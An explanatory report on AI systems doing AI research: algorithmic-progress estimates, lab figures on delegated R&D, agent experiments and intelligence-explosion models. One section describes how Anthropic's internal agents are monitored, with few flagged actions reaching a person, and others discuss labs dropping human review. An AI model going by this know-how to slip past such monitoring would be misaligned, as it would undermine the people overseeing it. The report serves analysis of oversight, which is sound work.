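AI could also apply people's standards for them. A report from the Future of Humanity Institute describes how AI services could develop new AI services, guided by concrete human goals and by models of what people would approve of. People would then choose the goals without having to follow how the services achieve them. However, a model of approval has to learn from judgements people have already made, so it could be badly wrong about a design unlike any they have judged.

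### Improving AI together

In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Weston and Foerster (2025), two researchers at Meta, instead want people to keep up with AI. They propose that laboratories train AI specifically to do research with people, and develop benchmarks for that skill as they did for coding. People and AI would choose problems, design experiments and analyse errors together, and the AI would help people improve their own knowledge and abilities.

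They argue that this would be both faster and safer than having AI improve itself alone. AI isn't yet mature enough to do all the research, and it's currently good at different things from people, so a team can combine their strengths. People who take part at every step also have more chances to notice when the research could lead to harm.

The proposal is a position paper without experiments, but some evidence supports the claim about speed. Mind Matters cites an older study in which Brian Woolley and Kenneth Stanley combined human judgement with a search that rewards designs for being new. The combination found solutions significantly faster than fully automated searches. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested were weakest at judging their own progress, and a human partner could help with that.

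The case for relying on co-improvement in the long run is much weaker, partly because of Weston and Foerster's own predictions. They expect AI to "continue to outpace us in more and more dimensions", and they expect successful co-improvement to end in a superintelligence that can improve itself. Yet they want people to remain a necessary part of all decisions. If AI becomes better at every part of the research, people will be necessary only because a rule requires their involvement.

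Requiring a person to understand every design before the AI may build on it could slow research. If an AI finds ten promising designs a day and a person needs a full day to understand one, research runs at a tenth of the possible speed. Reviewing faster without understanding doesn't help. A reviewer who can't tell good designs from bad ones and rejects half of them loses half of the good ones, and the remaining designs are no better on average.

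A laboratory racing its competitors would be tempted to drop the review, and Weston and Foerster propose nothing that would stop it. Clark (2025), in issue 437 of his AI research newsletter *Import AI*, called co-improvement a sensible goal that may be hard to achieve. People could instead approve only the aims and the tests and leave the designs to the AI. This would take far less of their time, but they would have to guide the work by results alone, without understanding the designs.

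## How much of AI progress comes from architecture?

If AI designed architectures and people did everything else, AI could speed up only the progress that comes from architecture. Models also improve because laboratories use more computation, better training data and better training methods. Architecture's share of progress is hard to measure and depends heavily on whether the period studied includes the invention of the transformer.

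### Less compute for the same result

Researchers usually define algorithmic progress as the reduction in training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. They measure compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are individual additions and multiplications. If a benchmark score takes 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to reach this year and better methods reach it with 2.5 × 10<sup>23</sup> next year, algorithmic progress for that year is 4×. A laboratory that still uses 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP then gets a model that would have taken 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> with the old methods.

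The name is slightly misleading, because the measure includes anything that saves training compute, whether that is cleaner training text or a new kind of layer.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, fitted a scaling law to over 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months, or fell roughly threefold per year. Growth in compute contributed more to the improvement over those years than better methods did.

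In December 2025, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated the rate in a different way. They combined 38 benchmarks into one scale of capability, on which GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. They then assumed that

$$C = k \ln F + b,$$

where $C$ is a model's capability, $F$ its training compute, $k$ the benefit of extra compute and $b$ the quality of the methods. To find $k$, they used three generations of Meta's Llama models, because models of one generation differ in size but share a recipe. The average $k$ was 0.168, and among leading models $b$ rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell each year by a factor of

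$$e^{0.297/0.168} \approx 6.$$

Small errors in $k$ have large effects because $k$ is in the denominator of an exponent. Using only the second Llama generation gives an estimate of 4× per year, and using only Llama 3.1 gives 20×.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, published much higher figures in the same month. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tracks the least compute any model had used to reach each of a series of capability levels. The median rate at which that compute fell is 16× per year, and a weighted average across the levels is about 60×. One level has a rate of 30,000× because xAI's Grok 3 reached it first and Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed about a week later with far less compute. MIRI concedes in the full version of the post that nobody made that much algorithmic progress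 in a week. Leaving out Grok 3 and one large Llama model lowers the weighted average to 44× but keeps the median at 16×, so the median is the safer figure.

| Estimate | What it covers | Rate per year | Stated range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Initial training on text, 2012–2023 | 3× | 1.5× to 64× (revised later) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Leading models, mostly initial training | 6× | 1× to 50× |
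| MIRI | Catching up with earlier models, 2023–2025 | 16× or 60× | 2× to 200×, around an overall guess of 20× |

Some of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. MIRI's figure describes how quickly later models catch up with earlier ones, which they can do partly by learning from the earlier models' outputs. DistilBERT, a small early language model, kept 97% of the abilities of the larger model it learned from, with about 3% of the training compute. An AI trying to surpass the best existing model has no better model to copy, so the catch-up rate probably overstates how quickly it could improve.

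Harder performance targets also make algorithms look more important, because early models might need almost unlimited compute to reach them, according to *Revisiting algorithmic progress* by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends. The 2024 estimate also assumed that all laboratories had equally good methods at any given time. Anson Ho, its first author, now calls that assumption "clearly false" in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. His best guess for algorithmic progress across all of training is 10× per year, with an 80% chance that the true rate lies between 2× and 50×.

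Ho also finds a rate of 10× per year suspicious. DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model, came out almost six years after GPT-2. At that rate, its methods should be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2's, yet the two designs look fairly similar.

### One large step

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to trace the gains to particular inventions. They trained modern transformers, transformers with older parts, and LSTMs, the recurrent networks that transformers replaced. A recurrent network reads text one token at a time and carries forward a memory of fixed size. The largest model had 29 million parameters.

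For each design, they fitted the curve

$$L = 1.9 + A\,F^{-\alpha},$$

where $L$ is the loss, 1.9 is the part that no model can remove, and $A$ and $\alpha$ are constants of the design. The exponent $\alpha$ was 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so the transformer gained more from each increase in compute. To match it, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute at an easy target and 29 times as much at a harder one. Setting the two losses equal shows that the transformer's advantage grows as its compute to the power $0.093/0.067 - 1$, or about 0.39. Ten times the compute multiplies the advantage by about 2.4.

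Replacing the modern transformer's activation function, normalisation, position encoding and learning-rate schedule with older versions barely changed the scaling exponent. The modern versions save about the same proportion of compute at every size.

Gundlach and colleagues extended the curves to 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, their figure for a notable model of 2023. The total gain over an LSTM comes to

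$$352 \times 3.7 \times 2.6 \approx 3{,}360.$$

The factor of 352 comes from the move from LSTMs to early transformers, and the 2.6 comes from all the smaller changes counted. The 3.7 comes from dividing compute better between model size and training text. Following the 2020 advice, a laboratory with ten times the compute would use 5.4 times the parameters but only 1.9 times the text. The 2022 "Chinchilla" study recommended increasing both by the same factor. Because the gains multiply, their shares are best compared by logarithm, which gives the transformer 72%, the new division of compute 16% and everything else 12%.

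These shares rest on a long extrapolation from small models. If the true gap between the exponents is up to 25% smaller or larger than measured, the total could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860, even if the curves still match the experiments at 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP. The LSTMs might also have done better with more tuning. But in all these cases, the transformer and the new division of compute still account for most of the gain.

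Scale dependence also makes the measured rate of progress depend on the baseline. If laboratories kept using the same mixture-of-experts transformer and only increased their compute, their algorithms would improve by about 63% per year relative to an LSTM, because the advantage over an LSTM grows with compute, but would stay 2× better than an ordinary transformer. Some of the measured progress therefore comes from applying more compute to an idea from 2017. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats this as weak evidence that past rates of progress are a poor guide to future ones.

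A small test may not reveal a scale-dependent improvement, which matters for an autonomous search. ASI-Arch's small test trained each 20-million-parameter model on a billion tokens, using about 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP per model. The transformer was already far ahead of the LSTM at that scale, so the test would have shown its advantage if the search had proposed it. The test would not have shown the benefit of the better division of compute, which by Gundlach and colleagues' formula saves only about 1% even at 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP.

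The gains from small improvements also overlap. Multiplying the gains that Gundlach and colleagues measured separately gives 21.7×, but the combined changes gave 7.9×. A search that tests changes one at a time and multiplies the results would overestimate its progress.

### Designs since the transformer

A team at Google published the transformer in 2017, and the later changes to published leading models mostly keep its overall plan.

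**Mixture of experts**, the design used in gpt-oss-120B, lets a model store more without a proportional increase in computation, because each token uses only a few of the experts. Gundlach and colleagues estimate the gain at about 2×, based on earlier studies.

More efficient attention mainly saves memory and time on long texts. As a transformer writes, it stores keys and values for all the earlier tokens. In grouped-query attention, which Meta used in Llama 3, several attention heads share one set of keys and values. If eight heads share a set, the store shrinks to an eighth of its size. DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention stores a compressed version, and sparse attention compares each token with only some of the earlier ones.

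**Hybrids** use linear attention in some layers and standard attention in the rest. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, for example, uses Gated DeltaNet in three of every four layers, so only the remaining quarter needs a cache that grows with the length of the text.

People designed all of these. In published work on large models, automated search has mostly adapted finished models to particular machines, as NVIDIA's searches did. Companies keep many of their best designs secret, so there could be unpublished exceptions.

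Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that the years from 2022 to 2024 brought little change besides larger models and more data. He sees signs that architecture has begun to matter more again, including DeepSeek's attention mechanism and Google's Gemma 3n.

### The share within reach of a search

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, compared model design with data directly. They trained small models using combinations of published model recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The oldest collection held web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, and the newest held text that a trained classifier had selected as useful from a far larger crawl of the web.

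At 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP, the newer data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and the newer recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. On a log scale, the recipes contributed about a third of the combined gain. Architecture's share is smaller than that, because a recipe also includes the optimiser (the rule for adjusting the weights) and the learning-rate schedule.

This doesn't contradict Gundlach and colleagues. Their comparison starts with models from before the transformer and keeps the data fixed, whereas Patel and Han's starts after the transformer and varies the data. Together, the two studies suggest that architecture brought one very large gain and then a series of modest ones.

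Patel and Han also warn against concluding that work on models was unimportant. Much of it made larger training runs possible by preventing breakdowns or saving memory, and these benefits hardly show up in a test at 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP. Better data may also matter more for small models, which have less room for useless text.

| Source of improvement | Estimated saving in training compute | Could an architecture search find it? |
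|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352× at 2023 scale | Yes, if the search space allows it |
| Model recipes, 2019–2025 | 3.7× at small scale | Partly |
| Division between model size and text | 3.7× at 2023 scale | No, this is a training decision |
| Training data, 2019–2025 | 12× at small scale | No |
| Training models to reason at length | About 10× | No |
| Less memory when the model is in use | Not included in the measure | Yes |

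Gundlach and colleagues take the 10× figure for reasoning from an outside estimate, and reasoning requires more compute each time someone uses the model.

A rough calculation gives architecture's share of recent progress. On the capability scale described above, leading models improved by 0.55 points per year, of which about 0.3 would have come without any extra training compute. Methods and data together therefore account for just over half of all progress. If model recipes supply a third of that, their share is just under a fifth of the total. Counting the gain from reasoning lowers the figure to about 12%. These numbers come from studies of different models at different scales, so the true share could easily be half or twice this estimate.

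Even a small share could matter if AI worked fast enough. If architecture supplies a share $s$ of progress and AI makes that part $m$ times as fast, overall progress becomes

$$1 + s(m-1)$$

times as fast. With $s$ at one fifth, doubling the speed of architecture research makes progress 20% faster, and a tenfold increase makes it 2.8 times as fast. The second case requires finding ten years' worth of architectural improvements every year, along with the compute to test them. A successor to the transformer would count for far more than its predecessors' recent share suggests, but the agents described earlier have so far produced modest improvements to single components.

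An AI that can direct architecture research could probably also direct research on other parts of AI development, such as training data. ASI-Evolve has already used the same kind of loop to write rules for cleaning training text. Patel and Han report AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's observation that many past improvements in data look like ones automated researchers could find by training models on different versions of the data and comparing the results.

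## How much of their research have the laboratories handed to AI?

Anthropic and OpenAI have published figures on how much of their research and development their models now do. The companies, which sell these models, compiled almost all of the figures themselves from internal records. Most of the figures measure activity, such as lines of code or hours of running time, because that is easier to count than research progress.

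### Lines of code

According to Anthropic, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic counts only the merged lines it can trace to Claude. It considers the figure conservative because the tracing has gaps and some of the remaining lines come from programs that generate code automatically. Its leaders have put the share at 90% or more when scripts and experimental code are included.

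The share of code that Claude writes doesn't measure its share of the work. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. If Claude wrote 80% of that, the other 20% would still be 1.6 times an engineer's daily output in 2024. Much of Claude's code therefore seems to be additional rather than a replacement for code that people used to write. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

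Staff estimates are lower. In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 people on its research teams to compare their output using Mythos Preview, then its newest Claude model, with what they would produce without AI. The median estimate was about four times as much output with the model. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower, because METR has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

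Surveys of this kind can also mislead in the other direction. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily take over the jobs of the company's entry-level researchers. METR (2026), in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, pointed out that this conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, and found that the survey provided little evidence because of its size, its coarse questions and the way it framed them. METR added that AI could speed up research substantially before it fully automates anyone's job.

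### The work that Claude "leads"

In September 2026, Anthropic introduced an index that rates how independently Claude does each kind of research and development work. As Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains, the index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, full autonomy. The upper levels are the important ones here:

- At AL3, AI "collaborates". It does large parts of a task under close human direction.
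- At AL4, AI "leads". It completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.
- At AL5, AI identifies a problem, decides what work it requires, develops and tests a solution, and puts it into use without a person.

Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. By August, more than 90% of the work had reached at least AL3, the collaborative level, and over 64% was at that level. None of the work Anthropic measured had reached AL5.

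*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), describes how Anthropic built the index. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and grouped them into 542 categories of varying detail. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the levels. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges that no standard method exists and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries risks.

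A measure with thresholds can also make a small improvement look like a sudden jump. Suppose a quarter of tasks needed three human corrections in February and one in August, and the raters set the boundary between AL3 and AL4 at two. The index would rise from 0% to 25%, although each of those tasks needed only two fewer corrections. The rise from under 1% to 26% is probably real progress, but it doesn't mean Claude became 26 times as useful.

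The index also doesn't measure speed. If the 26% took no time and everything else took as long as before, the work as a whole would go $1/0.74$, or about 1.35, times as fast. The true gain could be larger, because Claude also speeds up work it doesn't lead, or smaller, because people still spend time supervising the work it leads.

Much of that supervision is automated too. Mint reports that in August about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. A monitoring program checks every action before the agent carries it out, and blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second program flags roughly 100,000 records of agents' work each week for further automated review, and about 50 of these reach a person. Engineers also supervise their own agents, so people see more than those 50 cases, but they can't be reading most of what the agents do.

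### A faster training program

With each model release, Anthropic gives the new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. The faster code has to pass the same correctness checks as the original. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

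The two Claude results are comparable because the task stayed the same. The factor of 52 doesn't apply to real training runs, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a real-world training speedup. If a program can be made to run 52 times as fast, over 98% of its original running time was avoidable, and engineers have presumably removed most such waste from the code that trains a leading model. The task also fixes the goal and the test in advance, so it measures how well Claude carries out a search that people have defined.

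### Agents on a research problem

In April 2026, Anthropic reported on agents that had more freedom. It had given a group of Claude agents the open AI safety problem of how a weaker model could reliably supervise a stronger one. The problem matters because people may have to supervise AI more capable than they are.

In the usual form of such an experiment, a weak model labels a set of examples, with some mistakes, and a strong model learns from those labels. Let $w$ be the score of the weak model on its own, $c$ the score of the strong model after training on correct answers, and $s$ the score it reaches with weak supervision. The result is the share of the gap that a method recovers:

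$$\frac{s-w}{c-w}.$$

Two human researchers recovered 23% of the gap between the weak model's score and the ceiling in about a week. The agents recovered 97% after 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computation. They proposed hypotheses, designed all the experiments and shared their findings with one another. If the weak model scored 60% and the ceiling were 80%, the researchers' result would be a score of 64.6% and the agents' would be 79.4%.

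The agents also had much more time. Two people working a 40-hour week would have spent 80 hours, a tenth of the agents' total. The comparison therefore shows that the agents reached a better score, but not that they made more progress per hour. Each agent-hour cost $22.50, so a laboratory may not mind the extra hours.

The more serious limitation is that the result "didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models", and Anthropic's account includes no score for those models. The agents may have found a method that works only at the size they tested, or only on the particular models and questions used to score it. Architecture searches fail in the same two ways. People also chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, so the agents never had to decide what counted as a good answer.

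Anthropic has tested that kind of judgement separately. It collected 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken an unhelpful detour, showed several models the work up to that point, and asked each for a next step. A Claude judge, given the outcome of the session, then compared each model's suggestion with the researcher's choice. The judge rated Opus 4.5's suggestion better in 51% of cases and Mythos Preview's better in 64%.

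In all 129 moments, the person had chosen badly. In another 127 moments, when the person's choice was strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If these two sets represented all research decisions, a model with win rates of 64% and 20% would beat people overall only if more than 68% of human choices were poor. The improvement between models is encouraging for Anthropic, but the results don't suggest that Claude should choose the next step on its own.

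### OpenAI's research intern

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", a goal it had set the year before. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that does clearly specified research under human direction, including tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI itself judged that its system meets the definition.

OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether its agents had succeeded at real tasks, and grouped the tasks by how long they would take a person. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But a person intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group, and OpenAI says that agents need more steering as tasks become more complex. The definition of the intern also includes tasks that take several days, which is longer than any task in this group.

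This is consistent with the announcement, because the definition allows for human direction and models released after July may need less help. But it means "a few days" describes the size of the task, not how long the agent can work alone. The figures also exclude sessions with uncertain outcomes, which probably include many of the more open-ended ones.

OpenAI also measures how much work its agents do. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, whereas until June agents had run for fewer hours than people worked. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time regardless of output, so an agent that takes eight hours over a job that a person could finish in two adds a full day to the total. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI notes that its computing power has also grown. It expects overall progress to speed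 up less than one might infer from these numbers.

OpenAI also sorted the text that its coding agents produce into six phases of research, from deciding what to work on to communicating the results. Very little of the text was high-level planning. This fits the company's statement that people still set priorities, but text volume is a poor measure of influence, because a one-sentence decision can end a project that has thousands of lines of code.

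OpenAI's next goal is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It describes this as a system that would advance deep learning and AI safety under human supervision, so even the goal falls short of the full autonomy in Anthropic's definition of recursive self-improvement. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist published a post at the same time saying he hoped the industry would slow down.

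### A model trained without people in the loop

*A-Evolve-Training* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Amazon, describes a more detailed example of delegated research. The researchers had agents post-train a language model with 30 billion parameters. Post-training takes a model that has learned from large amounts of text and trains it further to reason well or follow instructions. The agents entered their model in a public competition on logic puzzles.

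The process had four rounds, and people didn't intervene between the first and the final submission:

1. Eight identical agents each copied the same starting code, which people had written and checked. One agent ran it unchanged to measure how much scores vary by chance. The other seven each changed something different, such as the mix of training data or the learning-rate schedule.
2. Each agent trained a model, tested it on an internal set of puzzles and wrote a report.
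3. Another agent combined the reports and looked up the results on the competition's leaderboard.
4. A "meta agent" rewrote the research plan for the next round. It had to follow a set of rules that it could read but not change.

An earlier version failed. It had separate agents for data, training and testing, which passed unfinished work to one another like a human team. Shi and colleagues attribute the failure partly to unmeasured differences that built up with every handover, until nobody could tell which change had caused an improvement.

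| Round | Internal score | Leaderboard score |
|---|---|---|
| Starting code | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

The best human entry scored 0.87, and the agents' model ranked eighth of roughly 4,000 entries on 1 June 2026. In round 3, the agents raised the internal score sharply by training on equation puzzles, which had looked like the model's weakest area, but the leaderboard score barely moved. The meta agent concluded that the internal score had become misleading. For round 4, it asked for changes that might lower the internal score but raise the leaderboard score.

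Shi and colleagues call this a discovery because the system revised what it counted as evidence. The agents deserve some credit, since many searches would have kept pursuing the internal score. But people had already written rules that gave the leaderboard priority and treated a gap between the two scores as a warning sign. They had also told the meta agent to try a different kind of change if the leaderboard score stalled for two rounds. People had anticipated this type of problem, and the agents recognised a case of it and found a remedy.

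The remedy raised the leaderboard score by 0.01 points in a single run, which could be luck. The system also read the leaderboard after every round, so the test that produced the final score had helped guide the search. Shi and colleagues used the same system on models of 120 and 550 billion parameters. Those runs finished, but there are no human entries at those sizes to compare them with.

General-purpose agents do less well at post-training. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports tests in which agents trained a 4-billion-parameter model that initially averaged 4.5 over seven benchmarks. OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.6 Sol raised the average to 36.5, and Claude Code with Opus 4.8 raised it to 30.8, while the version trained by the model's developers averaged 44.8. Codex's version scored higher than the developers' on using software tools (93.5 against 84.0) but much lower on open-ended requests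 (13.6 against 49.2). Like the agents that worked on unpublished research questions, Codex did worst where a good answer is hard to define.

### Five levels of self-improvement

People use "self-improvement" for all of this, and for much simpler things. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers and found that researchers use the same terms for very different ambitions, from a model that revises its own answer to an AI that conducts AI research.

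In September 2026, scientists in China proposed a five-level scale in a paper on "the last AI built by humans", their term for an AI that could create its own successors. According to Live Science, people lead most of the development at the lower levels. At higher levels, the AI increasingly identifies its own weaknesses and decides how to address them. Eventually it makes "meta-improvements", which are changes to how it improves itself. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) describes a scale, probably the same one, that runs from carrying out improvements to improving the improvement process.

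Epoch AI's scale measures how much of a task AI does without people. The Chinese scale also measures what the AI can change. An agent that tunes the digit network all night without help could score high on Epoch AI's scale and low on the Chinese one, because it never changes how it searches. In A-Evolve-Training, the meta agent went somewhat further by rewriting its own research plan, but it couldn't change the rules for rewriting it.

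A-Evolve-Training also doesn't have the improved model run the next round. A better puzzle solver isn't necessarily better at training models. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) argues that a better product can't replace evidence about the process, and cites a review that found only limited evidence of lasting, compounding improvement. To show recursion, researchers would have to let the new model run the next round and compare its results with the old model's, using the same task and budget.

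Peter Bentley, the University College London professor who called for real-world testing, told Live Science that the idea of AI "magically" generating better and better AIs by itself is "nonsense". Computer systems have improved themselves for decades, he argues, through methods such as evolutionary computation and reinforcement learning, but they haven't done the research needed to build more powerful successors. In his view, an AI would also have to improve its own training and hardware, and it still depends on human expertise.

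Bentley is right about the history: Zoph and Le's 2016 controller improved with practice but only ever designed small networks. However, that controller could only choose from a list, while recent agents form hypotheses and rewrite training code, so they now do part of the research that Bentley says is missing. A-Evolve-Training improved another model's training, though not its own. None of these examples involves hardware, but an AI might make substantial progress through software alone.

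Kayla Blomquist, an AI researcher at Oxford, told Live Science that the paper describes a gradual handover of responsibility, so there may never be an obvious "last" model that people built.

### What people still decide

The laboratories have gone furthest in handing AI the work of proposing ideas and carrying them out. In the most independent projects, agents also choose the next experiment and change direction while working on problems that people set. People still make most decisions about aims and tests. At OpenAI, they set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. These last decisions include the ones with the largest budgets.

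Checking is under the most pressure. Der Spiegel (2026) reports that Anthropic's developers have to go through Claude's code line by line because the model too often invents something that doesn't work. Anthropic says that human review has become a bottleneck as the amount of code grows, so another copy of Claude now also reads every proposed change. The company estimates that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its Claude website. Handing over the checking completely would be risky because the reviewer would have missed the rest, although people missed them too.

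Neither Anthropic's report nor OpenAI's gives a separate figure for architecture. Anthropic's 542 categories may include architecture, but the 26% figure combines all of them. OpenAI's "design" phase covers research ideas and engineering plans of every kind. The training-code task rewards faster code, and A-Evolve-Training searched for better data and training settings without changing the base model's structure. The published gains from AlphaEvolve at Google include a faster attention kernel but no new architecture.

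Anthropic counts the transformer and mixture-of-experts models among the few ideas that changed the field, and says that such ideas arrive years apart. Most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well. But Anthropic also considers the possibility that this kind of progress will stall, and that resuming it would take a new architecture to replace the transformer. Claude's record in making code faster is weak evidence that it could find such an architecture.

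## When does self-improvement speed itself up?

The idea that AI might improve itself faster and faster goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1966) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses anyone in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design even better ones. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow, and that people would never need to invent anything again.

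Self-improvement doesn't necessarily speed up just because every machine can design a better one. It also depends on how much better each new machine is and how long it takes to design. Suppose the first machine has an ability of 100, and its successors add 10, then 5, then 2.5, with the gain halving each time. Every machine designs a better one, but none reaches 120.

### Returns on improvement

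Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, turned Good's claim into a question about returns, meaning how much an AI gains when it uses its improved abilities to improve itself further. The philosopher David Chalmers saw the key issue as a "proportionality thesis", the claim that any increase in a designer's intelligence leads to an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. The thesis fails in the example above, where a gain of 10 leads to a gain of only 5.

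Yudkowsky illustrates the question with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi started in Chicago in 1942. Its behaviour depended on $k$, the average number of new neutrons each neutron led to. The reaction grows if $k$ is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. Fermi's reactor had a $k$ of 1.0006, and its neutron count doubled every two minutes. At that rate, the count doubled 14 times in the 28 minutes before he shut the reactor down, growing by a factor of about 16,000.

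The doubling took minutes only because 0.6% of the neutrons came out after a delay, and without them $k$ would have been below 1. With the same $k$ and no delay, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second. The speed of a feedback loop therefore depends on how long each round takes as well as on the return. For AI, a round includes designing, training and testing the successor.

Yudkowsky sketches an argument for each of three outcomes. Improvement might fizzle out because search spaces are so vast that each equal step takes many times more computing power than the last. For example, 1,000 units of effort might bring a gain of $\ln 1{,}000$, or 6.908. Adding that gain to the effort raises the result only to 6.915, and further rounds change almost nothing. Alternatively, AI might become one of many contributors to a world economy that already grows roughly exponentially, so that growth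 picks up gradually. The third possibility is an explosion, because an AI could use its inventions to give itself a larger, faster or better-designed mind, whereas human brains stayed about the same while inventing everything from agriculture to computers.

He defends the third outcome. He notes that evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so substantial gains in intelligence don't always require exponentially more effort. But he suspects that in many sciences, exponentially growing investment yields about the same progress every year. He concludes that no single law of growth covers all these cases, so one historical example can't settle the question for AI.

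Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* puts the two sides of the problem into one equation, which *Superintelligence 6*, a discussion of the book, gives as

$$\text{rate of change in intelligence} = \frac{\text{optimisation power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}.$$

In Bostrom's equation, the rate at which a system gets smarter is optimisation power, the effort that goes into improving it, divided by recalcitrance, how hard it is to make progress with that effort. If the AI supplies the effort itself, optimisation power rises as it improves, but recalcitrance may rise too as the easy improvements run out. Bostrom distinguishes a slow takeoff over decades or centuries, a moderate one over months or years, and a fast one over minutes to days. Without a measurement of recalcitrance, the equation is compatible with all three.

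### A model of the loop

Economists have a more precise version, based on a 1995 model of innovation by Charles Jones. Let $A$ be the level of software, so that $A = 2$ means getting the same result with half the computation. Let $R$ be the research input. Then

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = A^{1-\beta} R^{\lambda}, \qquad \text{so the growth rate is} \qquad \frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \frac{R^{\lambda}}{A^{\beta}}.$$

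The exponent $\lambda$ sets how much extra research helps. If $\lambda$ is 0.8, doubling the research input yields 1.74 times as much progress, perhaps because researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent $\beta$ sets how quickly improvements become harder to find. In Bostrom's terms, $R^{\lambda}$ is the optimisation power and $A^{\beta-1}$ is the recalcitrance.

As long as people do the research, $R$ grows only if laboratories hire more of them or give them better equipment. If AI does the research, better software raises $R$ directly, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. The simplest assumption is that $R = A$. The growth rate is then $A^{\lambda-\beta}$, which rises with $A$ if $\lambda$ is greater than $\beta$. In other words, growth speeds up if

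$$r = \frac{\lambda}{\beta} > 1,$$

and slows down if $r$ is below 1. At exactly 1, software doubles at regular intervals, like money at a fixed interest rate.

Suppose that $\beta$ is 1 and the first doubling takes a year. The time needed to get from $A$ to $2A$ is

$$\int_A^{2A} \frac{da}{c\,a^{\lambda}} \;\propto\; A^{1-\lambda},$$

where the constant $c$ sets the length of the first doubling. Each doubling therefore takes $2^{1-\lambda}$ times as long as the one before. That factor is 0.87 for a $\lambda$ of 1.2 and 1.15 for a $\lambda$ of 0.8.

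| Doubling | $\lambda = 1.2$ | $\lambda = 0.8$ |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 10.4 months | 13.8 months |
| Fifth | 6.9 months | 20.9 months |
| Tenth | 3.4 months | 41.8 months |
| All ten together | 5.8 years | 20.2 years |

In the first case, infinitely many further doublings would fit into less than two more years. Software can't become infinitely good, so the model must become inaccurate before then.

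In the second case, the feedback loop still operates, although each doubling takes longer than the last. The tenth doubling adds 512 times as much to $A$ as the first and takes only three and a half times as long. Positive feedback loops are common, so Forethought asks under which conditions one leads to accelerating growth.

The ratio $r$ determines whether growth speeds up, but not how sharply. If $\lambda$ is 0.6 and $\beta$ is 0.5, $r$ is again 1.2, but each doubling takes 0.93 times as long as the last, and ten doublings take 7.5 years instead of 5.8.

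### Estimates of r

Past research by people offers a way to measure $r$. If software has improved at a steady rate $g_A$ while research input grew at a steady rate $g_R$, the ratio $R^{\lambda}/A^{\beta}$ must have stayed constant. This requires $\lambda g_R = \beta g_A$, so

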